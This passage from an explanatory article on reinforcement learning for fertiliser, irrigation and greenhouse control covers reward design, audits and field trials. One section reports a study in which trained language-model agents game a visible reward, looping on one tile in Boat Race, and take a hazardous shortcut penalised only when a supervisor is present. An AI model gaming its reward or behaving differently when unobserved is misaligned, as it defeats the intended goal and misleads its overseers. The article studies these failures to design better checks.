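The training algorithm runs each season four times and favours the choices made in the better runs. Fertiliser lowers the score unless the crop responds well enough to offset the deduction, so an agent with poor timing gains by applying less. Once all four runs apply nothing, their rewards are identical and the algorithm has no better run to favour. The three potato training runs without reasoning stopped after 14, 17 and 27 of their 200 planned steps. Earlier maize agents with limited observations had the same problem. Reasoning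 may help because it makes the four runs more varied, though the researchers haven't isolated the cause. With a different language model, Llama-3.2-3B, the agent without reasoning did better than the one with it on four of five WOFOST tasks, based on a single training run of each kind.

Training without reasoning worked when the objective was yield, which leaves out input costs, but two of the three runs on the mixture of objectives ended with the agent applying nothing or almost nothing. Adding the cost of fertiliser brings the score closer to the farm's real objective, but it also makes it easier for the agent to settle on applying nothing.

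If the objective never changes, a language model may not be worth using. The potato agents with reasoning clearly beat an ordinary neural network that was trained with the same number of passes over each batch of data and scored 5.99 tonnes. With eight passes, an ordinary network scored 9.35 tonnes, but only in a single run. The language model needed two high-end graphics processors for about eight hours, while the ordinary network trained in a similar time on a computer without a graphics processor.

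### What a prompt can't supply

Renaming the observations, or replacing their names with codes and a glossary, did little harm. But when the researchers removed the available nitrogen, phosphorus, potassium and soil moisture from the prompt, the average score fell to 0.94, compared with 4.4 to 5.4 for other versions of the observations. The untrained model scored 1.39 without the same information. A well-written objective doesn't help an agent that can't tell whether the crop needs nutrients or water, and soil nutrients are among the things farmers find hardest to measure every week.

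Agents that had trained with nitrogen and water on separate menus of actions did worse, on average, than the untrained model when a new menu offered both.

Nor does the prompt describe how crops and soil respond in a particular simulator. The researchers trained agents in one simulator and tested them in the other two, which gives six transfers. Four of them scored below the untrained model in every run:

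| Tested in | Untrained | Trained in one of the other simulators |
|---|---|---|
| WOFOST | 2.33 | 2.13 (DSSAT), 1.94 (Cycles) |
| Cycles | 0.98 | 0.89 (WOFOST), 0.85 (DSSAT) |
| DSSAT | 0.00 | 0.45 (WOFOST), 0.31 (Cycles) |

The gains in DSSAT are less impressive than they look, because the untrained model produced no valid answers there. The simulators also differ in their sites, observations and permitted actions, so the results don't show which difference caused the losses. Still, training seems to have taught the agents habits that suited one simulator, and moving to a real farm would be another change of the same kind.

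An agent trained on a mixture of simulators, actions and objectives did better. On DSSAT profit, a combination it had not been trained on, it achieved about 86% of the gain of an agent trained specifically for that task. But on profit in WOFOST and Cycles, it averaged slightly less than the untrained model.

### When the reward and the written goal disagree

During training, AgriManager always pairs the objective in the prompt with the matching reward, so an agent is never told to keep water clean and then rewarded for grain. On a farm, the prompt and the reward could easily be mismatched. A designer might describe the whole objective in the prompt, including healthy soil and low pollution, and then train on simulated yield because it's the number available.

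*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) studied what training does when the reward and the real goal differ. It used small grid-based tasks from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017). These tasks have a performance score that the agent never sees. In the Boat Race task, the agent earns points for entering arrow tiles in the right direction, but the real goal is to complete laps. It can collect points indefinitely by stepping on and off a single tile.

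Çağatan and Zhao trained language models with up to 14 billion parameters on the visible points, using the same family of algorithm as AgriManager. In Boat Race, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models learned to step back and forth. They earned about 22 points while their hidden score ended near zero, compared with about 50 for completing laps. Training produced this gap, since the untrained models did badly on both measures and didn't show it.

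The prompts deliberately left out the goal and listed only the grid, the agent's symbol and the possible moves, so these results don't directly test a written goal. A low hidden score before training may therefore mean that a model guessed the task wrongly.

One comparison tested a much larger model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, with and without a stated goal. In Boat Race, its hidden score was −9.06 without the goal and 21.96 when it was told to complete laps. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a version trained to reason at length, scored 48.42 with no stated goal. As Çağatan and Zhao conclude, making the task explicit doesn't by itself remove the failure, but it did close more than half of the gap between the two models. The remaining shortfall looks more like poor play than gaming, because the Instruct model earned only 6.82 visible points and an agent exploiting the arrow tiles would have earned more.

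An experiment by Çağatan and Zhao is more worrying. They used a task in which the agent loses visible points for taking a hazardous shortcut only when a supervisor is present, and added instructions to explore unvisited areas and question the obvious move. The model explored more at first, but after finding the shortcut it settled on the same unsafe route it had taken without the instructions. Here the reward outweighed the written instructions, although they concerned how to search and not what to aim for.

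For farming, the two studies are compatible. A language model can probably pursue a new objective after training on yield, at least if the new objective also rewards a good harvest. But if training repeatedly rewards grain while clean water is a goal only in the prompt, the agent has no incentive to act on the prompt. Neither study tested this directly by putting the farm's full objective in the prompt, training on yield alone, and recording the leaching and the nitrogen surplus.

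### Language models with fixed limits around them

One way to avoid the conflict is not to train on a reward at all. Kaushik, Tan and Yu (2026), in *Toward Self-Adaptive Physical AI*, had several copies of a language model manage simulated wheat in WOFOSTGym without further training. One copy proposed an action, another adjusted the amount, and a fixed program blocked anything outside set limits. The system did about as well as a conventional reinforcement learning agent in the weather that agent had trained on, and much better at a new site with different soil and weather. It also used far less fertiliser and water.

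The comparison favours the language model, because the conventional agent had trained on one site and one year's weather. Low fertiliser use doesn't prove good farming either, as the soil-mining agent at Lelystad showed. Kaushik and colleagues also leave the most important part of the objective vague, because they describe it as yield minus resource use, with a weight to set the trade-off, but the printed formula omits the weight. The copy of the model that checks the amount can't cancel an application that the crop doesn't need.

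*Mímir* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the language model less authority. The language model only suggests how much to irrigate. A fixed soil-water model then predicts the consequences, and the software compares the suggestion with alternatives, including not irrigating. The software chooses the option with the fewest predicted violations and, among those, the lowest cost. Irrigation can never exceed what the soil can still hold after the expected rain. The language model can keep lessons from past seasons, but they can't alter the limits, the soil-water model or the cost formula.

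In a test on past field data from Michigan, Texas and Colorado, the system used about 51% less irrigation than the historical schedules, at a lower calculated cost. Nobody grew a crop under its control, so the result depends on the model used for the calculation. The design protects the field from a bad suggestion, but it also means that a formula makes the final choice. The soil-water model doesn't include an aquifer, so telling the agent to spare the neighbours' wells could change its suggestion without changing how the software ranks the options.

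## Testing a policy on measures it was not trained on

Every agent described so far follows a formula in its training reward, its prompt or the software that ranks its options. A high score on that formula can't show what the formula leaves out, so a designer has to measure something else. The checks below start with those that need only a computer and end with a test on a real crop.

1. Report physical quantities beside the reward. Yield, nitrogen applied, surplus, losses, water use and the nitrogen left in the soil can expose a term that the reward lacks. The wheat agent trained on profit earned as much as standard practice, and only the surplus showed how much extra nitrogen it left behind.
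2. Compare the policy with no input, with standard practice and with a plan made in full knowledge of the weather. An agent that only matches the no-input baseline has probably settled on doing nothing, as some of AgriManager's potato agents did. If the farm would do better under standard practice, the agent has hacked its reward. The plan with known weather, if an optimiser makes it for the same reward, helps to separate a bad reward from bad training.
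3. Test on years, soils and prices that the agent never met, to catch a policy that fits one setting too closely. The agent in *Deep reinforcement learning for irrigation scheduling using high-dimensional sensor feedback* passed the test for years. New prices don't even need a new simulation, because the designer can recalculate profit from the recorded yields and doses.
4. Look at each year separately, and at the worst years in particular. One wheat agent trained in CropGym came close to the best possible plan in most test years. But in 2006 and 2010, which were dry, the best plan was to apply nothing, and the agent fertilised anyway and ended with a negative reward. The median over all years hid this. A failure that occurs one year in ten also has about an 18% chance of never appearing in 16 test years, compared with less than 2% in 39.
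5. Search deliberately for implausible actions. A designer can have an optimiser look for schedules that combine a high reward with a large surplus, then ask an agronomist to read the top few. This is the most direct way to find loopholes such as the late dose on ripe wheat.
6. Replay the policy in a second crop model. A policy whose advantage disappears there was probably exploiting errors in the first model. Errors that both models share will not show up.
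7. Apply the reward to records from real farms. If the farms with the highest scores are not the ones that did well, the reward is suspect. Records can't test an action that no farmer took.
8. Run a field trial. Only a real crop can reveal an error common to all the models, or advice that the farm's sensors, machines and staff can't carry out.

### Auditing a greenhouse reward part by part

Bie, Xu and Wang (2026) ran several of these checks on one reward in *Calibration-First Reward-Component Auditing for Reinforcement Learning Control in Smart Greenhouses*. Their real data came from the Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge, a competition at Wageningen University & Research in which each team's software runs a real greenhouse compartment.

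They trained agents in GreenLight-Gym, the tomato greenhouse simulator, whose usual reward combines crop income and energy cost in one number. A small gain in that number could come from healthier plants, a mild week or a quirk in how the simulator treats the screens. Bie and colleagues therefore added seven named parts:

$$r_t = 0.7\,r_t^{\text{native}} + 0.3\sum_{k=1}^{7} r_{t,k}.$$

Two parts concern temperature, and the others concern carbon dioxide, humidity, lamps, screens and the overall use of heating, carbon dioxide and lamps. Each contains a rule that a grower would recognise. For example, the agent earns points for adding carbon dioxide only when daylight is reasonably bright, the vents are less than 30% open and the concentration is below 800 parts per million (ppm). It loses points for adding the gas at night or with the vents wide open, when much of it would be wasted.

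Training with the extra parts barely changed agents' scores on the usual reward. Tomato agents trained with them scored 169.5, compared with 168.8 for agents trained on the usual reward alone. Every agent beat the simulator's rule-based controller.

Bie and colleagues then replayed the heating, ventilation and other actions recorded in the second challenge, and adjusted 12 simulator settings to bring the simulated climate closer to the one measured in the real greenhouse. The table shows how much the typical error fell for each team's compartment. A negative number means that the error grew.

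| Team | CO₂ (ppm) | Relative humidity (percentage points) | Temperature (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AICU | 113 | 4.2 | −0.03 |
| Automatoes | 1,759 | 6.4 | −0.83 |
| Digilog | 63 | 2.2 | 0.65 |
| Reference | 91 | 4.3 | 0.84 |

The published average for carbon dioxide is a fall of 563 ppm. This average includes three of the four teams twice, because two ways of preparing the data gave identical results for them. With each team counted once, the average is 506 ppm, and without Automatoes it is 89 ppm. The calibration helped every compartment, but the improvement was roughly 100 ppm for most of them.

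The test also covered only a day and a half for each team. Bie and colleagues used a three-day window per team, choosing the settings on the first half and checking them on the second. The chosen settings include the weakest carbon dioxide supply and the strongest lamps that the search allowed. They also include a floor area of 15 m², although the compartments in the 2024 challenge measured 96 m². Bie and colleagues warn against reading these values as estimates of the real equipment. A simulator with the wrong floor area can still reproduce a few days of climate, but it may be inaccurate when an agent does something the teams never did.

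When the same parts are scored on simulated and real data, mismatched scales can create a false gap between the scores. The simulator produces 96 values a day for each part, while the real records have one. When Bie and colleagues first compared daily totals with daily values, the temperature scores seemed to differ by about five points. After they matched the scales, the gap was at most 0.1. On the matched scales, calibration brought the simulated daily scores about 18% closer to the real ones on average, though only 62 of 112 individual comparisons improved.

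Bie and colleagues fitted a small decision tree to each of the six controls to find out what the agents had learned. A decision tree is a flow chart of yes-or-no questions, such as whether sunlight is above some level. The fitted trees had at most four questions in a row. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in a control that the tree reproduces.

| Control | Usual reward | With named parts |
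|---|---|---|
| Thermal screen | 0.652 | 0.835 |
| Lamps | 0.631 | 0.838 |
| Blackout screen | 0.592 | 0.750 |

The named parts made these controls easier to summarise in the original simulator, but not after calibration, when the trees reproduced about 94% of the variation under either reward. The agents could also make only limited changes to the rule-based controller's actions, so part of the simplicity probably comes from that controller.

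A tree can imitate a policy well even if the policy is bad. For the lamps, wind speed was the most important input under both rewards. Lamps should respond mainly to daylight, so wind may be a proxy for the season or the weather in the simulator. A grower who saw this tree would have good reason to question the policy before installing it.

The link to real harvests was weak. Bie and colleagues scored the real teams on the named parts and compared that ranking with the ranking by yield. For the six cucumber teams of the first challenge, the rank correlation was 0.829. Of the 720 possible orders of six teams, 42 would give a correlation at least this strong in either direction, so the exact p-value is 0.058. For the tomato crops of the second and fourth challenges, the correlations were only 0.200 and 0.029.

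Bie and colleagues use these correlations to decide what to calibrate next and say that the correlations don't validate the reward. They note that their agents ran only in simulation, that they calibrated to one facility, and that they estimated energy use from control settings rather than meters. They recommend the audit as a check before a greenhouse trial and make no claim about yield.

### Net profit as the score for a real crop

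The challenge itself scores teams on net profit, which growers care about. In the first edition, held in 2018 with cucumbers, the winning algorithm harvested 6% more sellable cucumbers than experienced growers and earned 17% more, according to *Cherry Tomato Production in Intelligent Greenhouses*.

Maree, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Greenhouse Cultivation of Dwarf Tomato*, describe the fourth edition, which ran in autumn 2024. Six teams, one of them made up of the researchers themselves, each controlled a compartment of dwarf tomatoes in pots. Besides the climate and irrigation, the software decided how far apart to space the pots and when to harvest. The score was

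$$\text{net profit} = \frac{(G - C)\,\rho}{D},$$

where $G$ is the value of a pot at harvest minus the €0.75 cost of the young plant, $C$ is the cost of growing it, $\rho$ is the average number of pots per square metre and $D$ is the number of days.

| Team | Ripe fruit per pot (g) | Pots per m² | Days | Yield (kg/m² per year) | Net profit (€/m² per day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDEAS | 219 | 39.7 | 70 | 45 | 0.34 |
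| MuGrow | 252 | 33.1 | 70 | 44 | 0.18 |
| Trigger | 268 | 33.4 | 80 | 41 | 0.13 |
| Reference | 275 | 25.3 | 74 | 35 | 0.13 |
| Agrifusion | 258 | 25.0 | 78 | 30 | 0.12 |
| Tomatonuts | 283 | 23.0 | 80 | 32 | 0.04 |

Yield per pot would have been a very poor score, because the team with the most fruit on each plant earned the least and the team with the least fruit earned the most. Yield per square metre ranks the teams much better, but it gives IDEAS and MuGrow almost the same score, although IDEAS earned nearly twice as much. MuGrow used far more artificial light and spent €0.74 growing each pot, compared with €0.44 for IDEAS.

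Net profit also left things out. IDEAS won mainly by keeping its plants close together until late in the season. The plants stretched to compete for light and became so entangled that staff struggled to move them. In several compartments, lower leaves turned yellow and thin stems made plants unstable. None of this lowered the score, and the fee for each change of spacing was fixed however hard the work was. Maree and colleagues also explain that people buy these plants for their looks. Nobody had a clear way to measure looks, so the organisers priced the pots by the weight and quality of the ripe fruit, and a shop might well have preferred another team's plants.

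Every team harvested 5 to 11 days too late to get its best score. An earlier harvest would have raised profit by 17% for IDEAS and by 50% for MuGrow. The formula made a pot worthless if less than a third of its fruit was red, so harvesting late was less risky than harvesting early. The overhead cameras also couldn't see the lower fruit well.

The real greenhouse also exposed a failure that a crop model would be unlikely to simulate. Trigger's software timed irrigation by the weight of some pots on a scale. Changes in the number of pots on the scale disrupted this, and the software stopped watering altogether until the team intervened.

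Each team had one compartment and one crop, so small differences in the table may be due to chance. The teams also kept their algorithms secret. The results therefore show how net profit works as a score, but not whether reinforcement learning is a good way to pursue it.

### Learned controllers against growers

Wageningen University & Research's *AGROS validation trial confirms the feasibility of autonomous control in greenhouses* describes a 2023 cucumber trial with three compartments. Growers controlled one, a digital twin controlled another, and a reinforcement learning agent trained on simulated crops controlled the third. All three aimed for the highest net profit, and the growers achieved it. The agent still produced a good crop, although the temperature varied more in its compartment than in the others.

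The contest was somewhat uneven. The agent took over only after three weeks, and it didn't control irrigation or fruit pruning. The growers were also better than average, according to Wageningen University & Research's *AGROS cucumber validation trial*. In January 2026 the university launched a second trial with the same three kinds of control (*AI, Digital Twin and cultivation experts' knowledge take on the challenge*).

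The software did better in other trials. In a tomato pilot in real greenhouses, *iGrow* reports 10.15% more yield and 92.70% more net profit than planting experts. Profit can rise much faster than yield when margins are thin. If prices and costs were the same for both, these figures would mean that the experts kept about 11% of their revenue as profit.

Tran's *Energy-efficient AI-powered Autonomous Greenhouses* (2025) reports on trials at Great Lakes Greenhouses, a large commercial cucumber grower in Ontario. In summer 2022, a learned controller and the growers each ran a zone of mini-cucumbers with the same dates and lighting. The controller's zone yielded 15.9 kg per square metre, 16% more than the growers' 13.7 kg.

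A later trial in winter 2024–25 is harder to interpret, because the greenhouse planted the controller's crop about three weeks after the growers' crop. It received less than half as much sunlight. The result depends on the measure:

| Measure | Growers | Learned controller | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yield (kg/m²) | 8.69 | 7.55 | −13% |
| Yield per unit of lamp light (g/mol) | 26.8 | 22.3 | −17% |
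| Yield per unit of all light (g/mol) | 10.2 | 13.2 | +29% |

A separate verification report compared yield with the electricity used for lighting. Tran objects that this ignores sunlight, and instead favors yield per unit of total light. That measure is fairer to a winter crop, but it assumes that plants use each unit of light equally well in bright and dull weather. Tran also works for Koidra, which made the controller. Nobody had settled the measure before the results came in, and Tran sensibly concludes that future projects should agree on it while they design the trial.

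### Outdoor trials and the missing soil measurements

Evidence from open fields is much more limited. One learned irrigation controller ran for 15 days on a plot of six almond trees and used up to 9.52% less water than a widely used scheme. Before each action, a model predicted the soil moisture, and the system switched to a more cautious action if the prediction looked unsafe. But the trial was too short to show how using less water affects the nut harvest or the trees' health.

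The winter wheat trials that Wageningen announced for Lithuania in 2025 could provide a useful comparison for fertiliser policies if they measure nitrogen surplus and losses as well as yield.

None of the trials described here measured long-term effects on soil. The dwarf tomatoes grew in pots of compost for less than twelve weeks. A field trial would have to run much longer. The efficiency agent at Lelystad left its field about 15 kg of nitrogen per hectare poorer each season. Suppose that the topsoil holds 6,000 kg per hectare and that sampling can reliably detect a change of 5%, or 300 kg. At a constant rate of loss, the decline would take 20 years to detect. Comparing the nitrogen that enters and leaves the field reveals the decline much sooner, although it requires estimating the losses to water and air.

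### When a check becomes a target

A separate measure stays independent only as long as nobody uses it to choose a policy. Suppose designers train an agent on profit, find that its policy causes too much nitrate leaching, adjust the reward and try again. After enough rounds, leaching is part of the training too, because the designers have been optimising for low leaching themselves.

Some of the apparent progress will then be luck. If a bad policy has a 5% chance of passing a check by accident, and the designers try 20 bad versions, the chance that at least one passes is

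$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64.$$

Selection can also shift the damage outside what the check measures. If the check counts leaching only until harvest, designers will tend to keep policies that leave nitrate in the soil, where winter rain can wash it out.

In the greenhouse audit, Bie and colleagues' score had a correlation of 0.829 with the cucumber yields of six teams, but an earlier version had reached 0.657 on the same teams. They didn't fit any weights to the yields, but comparing two versions on so few teams makes the better result a little less convincing. They also used the second half of each three-day window to screen out unsuitable simulator settings, so those data were not a fully independent test.

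Fixing the measures in advance removes much of the temptation. In the 2024 challenge, the teams knew the profit formula beforehand and lost access to their software less than two weeks after planting. The organisers also weighed fruit three times during the season and withheld the results from the algorithms.

Designers can also rotate their checks. With 39 years of weather, they could use 13 to compare versions, switch to another 13 for the next round, and keep the last 13 for a single final test. However, each set of 13 would contain few bad years. The third greenhouse challenge, on lettuce, changed the conditions between rounds. Liu and colleagues explain in their survey that teams in the online stage practised on four simulators with different weather, greenhouses and lettuce varieties, then had limited time to adapt to new conditions. In the real greenhouses, according to *Lettuce Production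 in Intelligent Greenhouses*, a practice crop grew in late winter and the crop that decided the winner grew in early summer.

Human review is harder to game because a reviewer can object to something that nobody thought to measure. The staff who had to untangle the tomato plants noticed a problem that the profit formula didn't measure. Agronomists and farmers could catch such problems in a fertiliser plan if designers ask them before it is final.

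### Farmers' trust as a check and as a reward

In *Developing and Integrating Trust Modeling into Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Jang and colleagues (2025) asked farmers, mostly from Iowa, to judge five nitrogen plans for maize. One was an expert's plan, and the others came from agents with different rewards. Of the 71 farmers who took part, 54 gave usable answers. The table shows their ratings after they learned where each plan came from and what it achieved in the simulator. Both ratings run from 1 to 5, and higher is better.

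| Plan | Applications | Nitrogen (kg/ha) | Leaching (% of expert's) | Net income ($/ha) | Preference | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 1 | 224 | 100 | 1,690 | 2.91 | 3.67 |
| Agent, penalty on leaching | 8 | 179 | 35 | 1,712 | 2.60 | 3.13 |
| Agent, neither penalty | 6 | 165 | 62 | 1,730 | 2.96 | 3.39 |
| Agent, penalties on leaching and labour | 3 | 169 | 38 | 1,749 | 2.83 | 3.58 |
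| Agent, penalty on labour | 4 | 175 | 54 | 1,747 | 3.70 | 3.39 |

The farmers saw that eight applications were too many to be practical. They liked that plan least, and about three-quarters of them thought that two or three applications were right. The simulator charged only about $7 per hectare for each application, so the plan still looked profitable in simulation.

Surprisingly, the farmers' favourite plan earned no more than the plan with penalties on both leaching and labour, needed one more application and leached more nitrate. Some farmers distrusted efforts to reduce leaching because they expected to lose income. When asked to divide 100% among four factors, the farmers gave yield 40% and environmental impact 17%. So although farmers can point out advice that won't work on a farm, they can't be relied on to represent the interests of people downstream. The sample is also small, and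 the farmers' trust didn't always match their preferences.

Wang and colleagues then turned the survey into a trust score:

$$T = \frac{Y}{8649}\cdot\frac{1}{\cosh\big(0.1(N-196)\big)}\cdot\frac{0.5}{|F-2.5|}\cdot\frac{E+1}{F+1}\cdot e^{-\left(\frac{L-0.14}{0.1}\right)^2}.$$

Here $Y$ is the yield, $N$ the nitrogen applied and $L$ the nitrate leached, all in kilograms per hectare. $F$ is the number of applications, and $E$ is how many of them fall in April or May. The score is highest for two or three spring applications that add up to about 196 kg, the middle of the range farmers said they used. It is also highest when 0.14 kg of nitrate is leached, the amount under the farmers' favourite plan.

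A new agent, trained on both the trust score and a farming reward, spread 190 kg in two spring applications. Its plan had a trust score of 0.867, compared with 0.01 for the expert's plan, which the farmers had trusted most. Wang and colleagues attribute the mismatch between the expert plan's score and the farmers' trust to a general confidence in human experts. They didn't show the new plan to any farmers, so its high score is a prediction from the formula.

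The formula also penalises low nitrate leaching, even though it means cleaner water. If the new plan leached no nitrate, its trust score would drop from 0.87 to 0.13. In simulations with 20% less rain, the score fell to 0.14, mainly because less nitrate leached.

A bigger problem appeared when temperatures were 5°C higher. An agent trained without the trust score applied 60 kg of nitrogen and harvested 4,873 kg of maize, while the agent trained with it still applied 190 kg and harvested 4,901 kg. At the study's prices, the extra nitrogen cost $195 per hectare and the extra grain was worth $6, so few farmers would trust that advice. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the score becomes unreliable in extreme weather, because the survey covered only a normal year.

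The farmers' answers were more useful as a check than as a reward. Designers can also consult farmers before training starts. SARE's *PRECISION*, an American irrigation project, used a survey to test the assumptions behind its agent's reward and to collect real figures for water costs and yields. After training, designers can show the agent's plans, including those for hot and dry years, to a different group of farmers and ask what would go wrong.
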